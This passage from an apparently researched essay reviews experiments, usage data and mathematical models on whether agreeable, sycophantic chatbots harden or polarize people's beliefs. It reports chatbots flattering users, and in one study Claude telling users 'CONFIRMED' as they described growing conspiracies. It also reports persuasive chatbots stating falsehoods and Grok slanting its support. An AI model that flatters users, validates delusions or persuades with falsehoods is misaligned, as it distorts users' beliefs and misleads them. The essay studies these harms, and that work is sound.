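These results would matter less if the products people use were more sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 per cent of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the modified one. Sycophancy rose slightly after 2024, but the rise was not statistically significant. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the modified chatbot.

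This comparison used the experiment's own instructions to the models and covers only their first replies, so it leaves out any effects that build up over a long conversation or through a chatbot's memory of its user. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. They report that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them or mirror their views. Bisbee and colleagues also found that replies moved modestly closer to the user's position as a conversation went on. A chatbot could therefore be more one-sided after a year of use than in the first few minutes.

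Companies might also make chatbots more sycophantic if customers wanted that, but participants showed no sign of wanting it. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoy validation, but they compared agreement with challenge. Both results could hold if people like being agreed with but already get as much agreement as they want from an ordinary chatbot.

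People asked for the chatbot more often on complex tasks and on tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones, so they did not seek it out where it would push them apart. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others (p = 0.02). If heavy use had taught people to use chatbots for flattery, we would expect them to have converged less. However, people who choose to use AI often may differ from others in ways unrelated to its effects.

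### Why other experiments found hardening

Much of the apparent conflict with the hardening experiments comes from their comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left opposing groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their other chatbot did. Had they compared only the two chatbots, as Myra Cheng and colleagues did in their experiment on real quarrels, they could reasonably have reported that sycophancy polarizes. In both projects, and in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, more agreement from the chatbot left people further apart or surer they were right. None of the three shows an ordinary chatbot hardening anyone relative to having no such conversation.

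The remaining difference is that the agreeable chatbot in the gun-control experiment made opinions more extreme than a chat about pets did, whereas the more sycophantic chatbot did not push choices further apart than having no chatbot at all. The instructions may explain some of this, since telling a chatbot to validate and affirm a person's perspective is stronger than adding a sentence about confidence. There are three other possible explanations.

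The first possible explanation is that Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes while Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices. Someone with money at stake has a financial reason to listen to an inconvenient point, unlike someone moving a slider about gun control. But the ordinary chatbot had similar effects on decisions with a correct answer and on matters of taste or morality, and some of the 30 decisions were hypothetical. The difference between attitudes and choices probably isn't the main explanation.

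Identity is a more plausible explanation. Changing your mind about abortion can seriously damage your friendships in a way that changing your mind about how much to save does not. Conlon and Schwardmann concede that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity or ego. Even so, the ordinary chatbot in the political experiments did not make people's views on such subjects significantly more extreme. Identity may keep a chatbot from bringing opposing views closer together without causing it to push them further apart.

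The amount of new information could have the same effect. Participants in the decision experiment had read about each task only minutes earlier, so almost any consideration might be new to them, whereas most Americans have heard the main arguments about guns many times. Participants who had at first misunderstood a task converged by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the rest, which is consistent with their having more to learn. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and no experiment has yet varied identity and information separately. If new information drives convergence, ordinary chatbots should narrow disagreements most on new questions, such as a council's plan for one street, and least on old disputes between parties.

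### Conversations that change minds without closing the gap

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) supports part of this account. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of them discussed policy proposals on topics such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot design, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

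The researchers compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups with people who may disagree, and questions competing experts. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after. Many political theorists regard these changes of mind as legitimate because people reach them by weighing reasons.

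About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. On average, then, people responded to ordinary chatbots somewhat as other citizens had responded to balanced information and debate. This is evidence against a simple picture in which people hear their own opinions back and don't change their views.

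But the two sides did not move closer together. On the questions about American politics, the deliberative polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinion by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it rose by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations. The rise was not significantly larger than any change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, because chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

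Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together and became more certain of their views. People who discussed policy with a chatbot changed their minds but did not move closer together. A researcher who measured only the gap between the two sides would consider the first result good and the second bad, even though the second group showed clearer signs of being open to reasons.

Chatbots built to persuade provide more direct evidence that talking with an AI can loosen a firm belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that these conversations lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, later work found that brief conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less,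 and that chatbots that supplied many facts were more persuasive than those that relied on good stories.

So people can change their minds even about subjects close to their identity, if they hear enough that is new to them. This weakens the case that identity alone explains why the experiments conflict. But the change may not be an improvement, because the fact-heavy chatbots also tended to state falsehoods, and the falsehoods persuaded people just as well.

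These were effectively challenging chatbots, and an ordinary one is unlikely to argue with a user so persistently. It may still challenge users, but less strongly. If Burn-Murdoch is right that ordinary chatbots almost never agree with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, people who raise such claims will usually meet at least some disagreement. A chatbot can agree with the user much more easily on questions that divide experts.

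## Whether the effects last, build up and reach enough people

Almost all the experiments described so far measured people within minutes of a single conversation. Agreement from chatbots could harden a society's beliefs only if the effect lasted beyond the conversation, grew with further conversations, and reached enough people. Researchers have followed users for a few weeks, and two AI companies have published figures on what people talk to chatbots about. But nobody seems to have measured how much of an agreeable chatbot's effect on opinions remains a month after a conversation, and the argument's fourth premise depends heavily on the answer.

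### Three weeks of agreeable advice

The main experiment on repeated use is one of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, about personal matters chosen from a list of 16. The researchers built the list around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. The neutral chatbot was more impartial than an ordinary one, because the researchers ran its replies through the model a second time to remove validating language.

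People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, whereas it should have risen if agreement made people steadily surer of themselves. People with the agreeable chatbot were surer of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than people with the neutral one. The agreeable-chatbot group also scored almost the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). They did not come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person, whereas participants in the experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues did so after a single political conversation.

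This experiment is the best evidence so far that the effects of agreement don't simply build up, but it was not a good test of whether a particular belief hardens. Participants could discuss a different matter each time, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they did not necessarily hear the same opinion endorsed 12 times. The topics were personal rather than political. Participants also rated their own intellectual humility, and a person could think of herself as open-minded while ignoring evidence against her view.

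People's feelings about talking to the chatbot and to each other did change. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. They became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people.

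The finding that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from a separate study of 592 people, who each had only one chatbot conversation. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than those who had talked to the neutral one (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). Because this result is about expectations after a single conversation, it doesn't show that three weeks of use made real conversations harder. The agreeable chatbot's users also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). This second result may matter more for a society's beliefs, since someone who feels no need to raise a subject with her friends won't hear their objections.

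### What remains after a week or a month

No study appears to have measured people's opinions again weeks after they talked to an agreeable chatbot. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots that researchers set up to change people's minds or feelings.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a persuasive chatbot for nine minutes on average. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion remained. Effects on feelings towards the other party seem to fade faster. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The political chat made them warmer towards Republicans, but most of the gain had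 gone a week later, leaving about 0.15 standard deviations.

The effect of agreement could last longer than either of these. A persuasive chatbot moves people away from what they already think, and afterwards their friends, usual newspapers and own memories draw them back. An agreeable chatbot strengthens the views they already hold, which the same influences would tend to reinforce. But people may quickly forget a familiar argument for their own side and remember a surprising objection. No one has tested either guess, so a figure of about 40 per cent a month is only a placeholder.

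### Whether people want more agreement

How often people have agreeable conversations with chatbots depends partly on whether they like them, and experiments seem to conflict on whether they do. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed validation. In an experiment on sycophantic advice with more than 2,400 people, participants were more willing to return to the agreeable models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for a chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

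Three newer experiments help explain the conflict. In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

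Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a similar experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published in 2026. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

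In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation. The participants talked to four versions of one model: ordinary, mildly agreeable, strongly agreeable, and an "objective" version with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They rated neither agreeable version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

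| Experiment | Chatbots compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, final study | Agreeable, neutral, challenging | Agreeable |
| Hall and Hart | Agreeable, challenging, ordinary | Agreeable over challenging, with ordinary close to agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly agreeable, mildly agreeable, ordinary, objective | Any of the others over objective |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary, by a tiny margin |

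Users seem to miss agreement when a chatbot gives them less than they are used to, but they don't want more than an ordinary chatbot provides. The two experiments that found the clearest preference for agreement compared agreeable chatbots with neutral or challenging ones. If this is right, companies have little commercial reason to make their chatbots more sycophantic, and some reason not to make them less so. But users may not object to accuracy itself. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed.

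The opinions of Naveed and Fain's participants followed a similar pattern. Opinions changed in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions of the chatbot. They moved away from the neutral point in 28 per cent of discussions with the ordinary chatbot and 26 per cent with the strongly agreeable one, but in only 19 per cent with the objective one. These figures are rough because only about 50 people used each version. They suggest that making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable changes little, at least in a short conversation about plastic bags.

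### How many people discuss contested beliefs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public figures on use, based on OpenAI's own records. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly 10 per cent of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Automated classifiers sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic. About 77 per cent of the messages concerned practical guidance, information or writing, and 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection.

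None of the 24 categories covers politics, religion or other contested beliefs. A question about immigration might count as a request for specific information, and help with a letter to the council might count as writing. The share of conversations in which a chatbot could harden someone's view of a public issue is therefore unknown, even for the most popular chatbot.

A second classification by Chatterji and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often people volunteer opinions to a chatbot. In 49 per cent of messages the user asked for information or advice, in 40 per cent they wanted the chatbot to produce something, and in 11 per cent they expressed views or feelings without wanting either. The 11 per cent includes greetings and small talk, so it overstates how often people volunteer opinions. But people also often express opinions in their questions. The resident who asks whether she is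 right that the plan will ruin the shops is asking for information, but she is also giving the chatbot an opinion to agree with.

A topic's share of messages can also make it look rarer than it is in people's lives. Lee reports a South Korean government survey from October 2026 of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 44.1 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8 per cent of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey can't be compared directly with message shares from a worldwide product, but a topic could easily take up 2 per cent of messages and still come up at some point for nearly half of users. Politics may also come up for many more users than its share of messages suggests.

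### How often conversations distort a user's picture of reality

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of them, including the two lead authors, worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations and rate, among other things, how far each could distort the user's beliefs about reality. A reply that let a wrong statistic pass counted as mild, one that validated a questionable belief as moderate, and one that confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information as severe.

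Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, ahead of invented facts. In some conversations Claude told users "CONFIRMED" as they described ever larger conspiracies against them, and treated technical glitches as proof.

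If such conversations were spread evenly, someone who talked to Claude twice a day would have one that visibly distorted their beliefs about once every three years. More likely, a few people have many of them. The count probably misses some cases, since people who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. It also relies on Claude to rate Claude's conversations, though in a validation sample its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time.

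These figures are a poor guide to whether chatbots harden a society's beliefs, because most hardening would not resemble a delusion. A chatbot that tells a resident her worry about the shops is well founded would rate as mild at most. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which is a private matter. Conversations about society and culture are more relevant, and about 5 per cent of them had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs or take over their moral judgments or decisions. The rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

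Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had left feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the rest, so the people affected do not seem to be put off. The proportion of conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

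### A calculation of the build-up

A simple formula shows how duration, frequency and reach combine. Let $e$ be the distance that one conversation pushes a person's opinion outward, $n$ the number of such conversations a month, and $s$ the share of any accumulated shift that survives from one month to the next. Each month the person keeps $s$ of the old shift and adds $en$. The shift stops growing when the amount lost equals the amount added, which happens at

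$$\text{lasting shift} = \frac{e\,n}{1-s}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that $e$ is 0.05 standard deviations, $n$ is two and $s$ is one half. The shift is 0.1 standard deviations after the first month, 0.15 after the second and 0.175 after the third, and it levels off at 0.2. If 5 per cent of adults use chatbots in this way and nobody else is affected, the average rise in extremity across the population is 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

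| Change to the inputs | Lasting shift in a regular user (SD) | Average rise across all adults (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Effect per conversation doubles to 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Conversations double to four a month | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Regular users double to 10% of adults | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Nothing survives the month | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 40% survives the month | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 90% survives the month | 1.00 | 0.050 |

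Doubling the effect, the number of conversations or the number of users doubles the average shift. Raising survival from zero to 50 per cent adds only 0.1 standard deviations to a regular user's shift, but beyond that the shift climbs steeply, and at 90 per cent it is five times as large as at 50. If the effects of agreement fade as fast as those of persuasion, survival hardly matters and the total stays small, but if they fade slowly, survival matters more than any other input in the formula. It is also the least understood input, since no one seems to have measured it for agreeable conversations.

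Even a good measurement after one month might not show whether the effect keeps building up. The formula assumes that the shift shrinks by the same proportion every month, which would cap the total at 0.17 standard deviations. But 40 per cent could also remain after a month because most of the effect vanishes within days and the rest is permanent. Each conversation would then leave a permanent shift of 0.02 standard deviations, and two a month would add up to 0.48 within a year and keep growing. Researchers would need at least two follow-ups, perhaps at one month and six months, to tell these possibilities apart.

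The other inputs are easier to check against evidence. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is modest for an agreeable chatbot. In the gun-control experiment, one conversation made opinions 2.68 points more extreme, or about 0.09 standard deviations if the standard deviation there was 30 points. Two conversations a month may be too many for most people, but it is plausible for someone who follows politics. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025, and the discussions in Naveed and Fain's study averaged 3.4 exchanges, so two discussions a month would take up about 6 per cent of a typical user's messages. Five per cent of adults would have been half of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, but a much smaller fraction of users in a country such as the United States, where 28 per cent of adults were already using it in late 2024.

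For ordinary chatbots, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot moved each side about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other. If the formula uses that figure and the other inputs stay the same, regular users settle 0.44 standard deviations closer to the opposite side, a larger change than the hardening in the first row of the table. This is surely too optimistic, because it assumes the chatbot can offer two new considerations on the same subject every month. Repetition would also weaken the effect of agreement, unless a chatbot with a memory became more agreeable over time.

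The calculation covers only how far opinions move. A similar calculation for hardening in the strict sense would require the change in a person's update ratio after one agreeable conversation, and no one has measured that.

### Whether the most easily influenced use chatbots most

Multiplying averages also hides a possible connection between how often people use chatbots and how strongly they react. Suppose half of regular users shift by 0.1 standard deviations per conversation and the other half do not shift at all. If everyone has two conversations a month, the average monthly push is 0.1. If the susceptible half have three and the others one, it is 0.15, although the average number of conversations has not changed. (These numbers are invented too.)

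The evidence for such a connection is limited and mixed. In the three-week experiment, the agreeable chatbot did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater prior trust in AI advice. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, those who used AI at least weekly moved further toward the opposing view than the others did. Both results count against the idea that heavy users' beliefs are the easiest to harden.

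Conversations with Claude were more likely to be potentially harmful when the user seemed more vulnerable or more dependent on the chatbot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Age may also matter. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages to ChatGPT, and if their political opinions are less settled than their parents', a chatbot could move them more easily in either direction.

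An average rise of 0.01 standard deviations could therefore come from 5 per cent of adults each moving by 0.2, or from one adult in 200 moving by 2. In the first case, hardly anyone would notice a change in the people around them. In the second, most people would keep their opinions but find that a few acquaintances had become very hard to talk to.

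## What happens when people also influence one another

The calculation of how effects build up treated each person as talking only to a chatbot. The fifth premise of the argument is that hardening persists despite contact with other people and other sources. Hardly anyone has tested this with real people, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. Chatbots keep opposing camps apart in some of these models and bring everyone to the same opinion in others. The results depend mostly on whether the modeller assumes that a chatbot repeats each user's own view back to them or influences everyone in the same way.

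### Averaging, with and without a starting opinion

Many of the models descend from one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to person $j$'s opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, and anyone can influence anyone else, directly or through others, the population ends up with one opinion.

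Suppose five residents start at +1 on the high-street plan and five at −1, and each gives 80 per cent of the weight to their own camp and 20 per cent to the other. The supporters move to 0.6 after one round and 0.36 after two, and after ten rounds both camps are within 0.01 of the middle.

Real disagreements can last for decades. To account for this, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in 1990 in which people also hold on to the opinion they started with:

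$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The weight on the starting opinion, $\lambda_i$, measures how stubborn the person is. At 0 the model is the same as DeGroot's, and at 1 the person never changes their opinion. At values in between, people's opinions usually move closer together and then stabilize without reaching agreement.

### Two camps with and without a chatbot

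An agreeable chatbot can have the same effect as extra stubbornness. If a resident's chatbot keeps endorsing the view he first brought to it, his starting opinion gains weight in every round, at the expense of other people's opinions. The two camps can show how much this matters. (The example and its numbers are the author's own.)

Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the starting opinion, and let $c$ be the share of the remaining weight that goes to the other camp. The two camps mirror each other, so both are always the same distance $d$ from the middle. After each round, the distance is

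$$d_{\text{new}} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-2c)\,d$$

The camps stop moving when the new distance equals the old one, which gives

$$d = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)(1-2c)}$$

| Situation | $\lambda$ | $c$ | Final gap between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Personal chatbots keep repeating each resident's original opinion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Residents give the other camp half as much weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
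| One chatbot pulls everyone towards the middle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles the final gap. A chatbot would have this effect if it repeated a resident's original opinion and accounted for about 22 per cent of the influence on him. Yet nobody becomes more extreme than at the start, when the gap was 2. A pollster who followed this town over time would see the camps converge and might conclude that the chatbots had helped. The harm is visible only in comparison with a similar town without chatbots, where the gap would have fallen to 0.43.

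The result also depends on which opinion the chatbot repeats. Suppose it repeats the resident's current opinion rather than his starting one. If it reduces the weight he gives to everything else equally, including his starting opinion, the camps take longer to settle but end up with the same gap of 0.43. If it reduces only the weight he gives to other people, by a fifth, the gap grows to 0.52.

Chatbots could also widen the gap if people talk to them instead of to opponents. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which 30 per cent of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". If they would otherwise have talked to people who disagreed with them, $c$ falls, and halving it widens the gap to 0.71. If they would otherwise have talked to like-minded friends, the gap could narrow.

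In the last row of the table, all residents use one chatbot that always takes the middle position, and they give it a fifth of the weight they would otherwise give to one another. The gap falls to 0.35.

An ordinary chatbot probably lies between these cases, since its replies lean towards the user's view but are often more moderate than a hardline user's. If its reply is always on the user's side but half as far from the middle as the user, and residents again give it a fifth of the weight they give to others, the final gap is 0.42, almost the same as with no chatbot. If the reply is 80 per cent as far from the middle, the gap is 0.47.

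The break-even point is 60 per cent because four-fifths of the people a resident listens to are from his own camp, which puts their average view 60 per cent as far from the middle as his. In a more segregated town, residents hear more from their own camp, so a chatbot can agree with its user more and still moderate him. The same chatbot could therefore narrow the gap between camps in a segregated town and widen it in a town where opponents often talk to each other.

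Like the averaging formula that John Burn-Murdoch used, these models can't reproduce the rise in extremity in the gun-control experiment. In these models, a chatbot that only agrees can at worst prevent people's beliefs from converging.

### An assistant with an outdated picture of its user

People's views change, so a chatbot with a memory may have an outdated picture of them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), studies how this could affect a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The paper models values, such as how much people prize security over self-expression, but the same mathematics could describe beliefs.

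Each simulated user has values $V$. The assistant has a model of those values, $M$, which it learned from the user's past behaviour. The environment has an optimum, $E$, which stands for the values that would serve people best under current conditions and moves as conditions change. Leaving out the influence of other people and random fluctuations, the values change in each step by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(M-V) + w\,(E-V), \qquad \Delta M = k\,(V-M)$$

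The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards the optimum with strength $w$. The assistant updates its picture at speed $k$ (Tomašev and colleagues write $\lambda$ for this speed). The assistant's pull resembles the stubbornness in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, except that the anchor moves. It lags behind the user, so the assistant always pulls towards who the user was a little earlier.

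If conditions stop changing, $M$ catches up with $V$, the pull disappears, and the assistant has no effect on where people end up. If conditions keep moving at a steady speed $v$, the user never catches up. Tomašev and colleagues derive how far behind the user stays, which one can write as

$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{k}\right)$$

Without an assistant, the lag is $v/w$. In the model's default settings, $\alpha$ and $k$ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. This is close to hardening in the strict sense, because the user responds more slowly to changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger "value lock-in" and prove that a stronger pull always makes matters worse in this model.

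They also simulated a sudden change in conditions. A population with a weak pull ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while one with a strong pull ($\alpha = 0.5$) stayed far from the new optimum. They describe the second population as trapped, but their simulation ended 120 steps after the change. At the default settings, the equations imply that the remaining distance eventually halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 31 with the weak pull and every 89 with the strong one. If nothing else changes, the strongly influenced population should still recover, but much more slowly.

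One might expect people to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the model, however, they judge it by how well it matches their own values, not by how well either of them fits the world. The probability of using it is

$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma\,\lVert V-M\rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a mismatch bothers the user. Under steady change, the mismatch is $v/k$, however far the two have fallen behind together. At the default settings, this puts the probability of use at 99.8 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Sycophancy makes it harder to escape by hiding some of the mismatch, which they represent by multiplying the exponent by $1-s$, where $s$ is the degree of sycophancy. In the version they analyse, though, $\alpha$ stays the same however much people use the assistant, so abandoning it would not free anyone from its pull. The trap explains why people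 keep delegating tasks to an outdated assistant, but the simulations don't show sycophancy itself hardening anyone's values.

Another equation lets the environment depend on people, since institutions partly follow public opinion. The assistants then slow institutions too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to the public as fast as people learn from experience, they change half as fast as outside conditions when there are no assistants, and a third as fast with the default assistants.

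Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens when its user has fallen behind and returns to normal once the user has caught up. Weakening the pull isn't enough, because the assistant's outdated picture of the user draws them back when the pull returns. This setback disappears if the assistant also updates its picture faster during the change. A company would have to know how far each user's values are from the ones they ought to have, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need some substitute for this distance. They also note that the assistant's pull could protect people when society moves in a harmful direction, such as toward eroding human rights.

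The conclusion that more influence is always worse rests on assuming that the assistant has no information beyond its user's past. An ordinary chatbot may also raise points its user hadn't considered, as in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. In the model, this would appear as a higher $w$. At the default settings, an assistant that doubled its user's speed of learning would exactly cancel the lag it caused.

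### When everyone gets the same influence

AI can also affect what people say to one another, through tools that rewrite their social media posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by asking them to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. All of the models shifted the opinions expressed. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. A model's stated opinion predicted the direction of the shift only moderately well (a correlation of 0.41), so audits that ask a chatbot for its views could miss this slant.

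Tsirtsis and colleagues then added such a tool to Friedkin and Johnsen's model. The AI shifts each opinion, as neighbours see it, part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$. If $m$ is the share of the original opinion that remains, a neighbour at $x$ appears to be at $mx + (1-m)\nu$. The AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes. The last row of the two-camp table is a case of this model, with $m = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0$.

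A small slant can grow because people pass it on. If everyone is equally stubborn and the network is balanced, so that each person's influence on others adds up to the same total, the final shift in average opinion is the slant of a single round of editing multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

For the two camps, with $\lambda = 0.1$, this comes to 3.2. If the tool favours the plan, with $\nu = 0.5$, one round of editing moves the average by 0.1, but the average ends up at 0.32. The supporters settle at 0.50 and the opponents at 0.15, so both camps end up in favour. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the original slant.

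At $\lambda = 0.3$ the multiplier is only 1.6, so a population that personal chatbots had made more stubborn would be harder for a shared chatbot to steer. But it would also respond only half as much to a reliable source that reached everyone.

Real systems can exert both kinds of influence. On the social network X, Grok can explain other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind this feature on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims backed the writer and 10 per cent contradicted the writer. When a post opposed them, more than half of the claims backed the writer and 4 per cent contradicted the writer. Grok therefore tended to support whatever the post argued, but gave more support to posts opposing abortion rights. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream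 narratives", the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

A shared AI might instead learn its opinions from the public. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends DeGroot's model with an AI that repeatedly averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each person starts with an independent clue about some fact, so the best possible answer is the average of all the clues. People always end up agreeing, as in DeGroot's original model, but not necessarily on that answer.

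The AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves. If the AI updates too quickly, practically no weighting of the two groups in its training improves the final consensus across a range of plausible societies, though some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. Giving the majority too much weight makes the consensus worse, and the harm increases with segregation between the groups. When the two groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, any weight on the majority above 80 per cent is too much.

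In the model, consensus improves on every topic when each topic has its own AI, trained on the people with first-hand knowledge of it. This result doesn't support sycophantic personal chatbots, because each one specializes in its user's opinions rather than in a subject and has no information from other people to pass on.

### When people ignore opinions far from their own

In the models above, people give opponents the same weight however far apart their opinions are. Bounded-confidence models, such as the one Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, drop this assumption. Each person averages only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. Everyone can reach agreement if that distance is large, but if it is small, the population breaks into clusters that no longer influence one another.

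Rodrigo's model of an AI oracle, which reports the community's average opinion, belongs to this family of models. When people always listened to the oracle, giving it 1 per cent of the weight was enough to bring everyone to the same opinion. When they listened only if its answer was already close to their own view, separate clusters of opinion usually survived.

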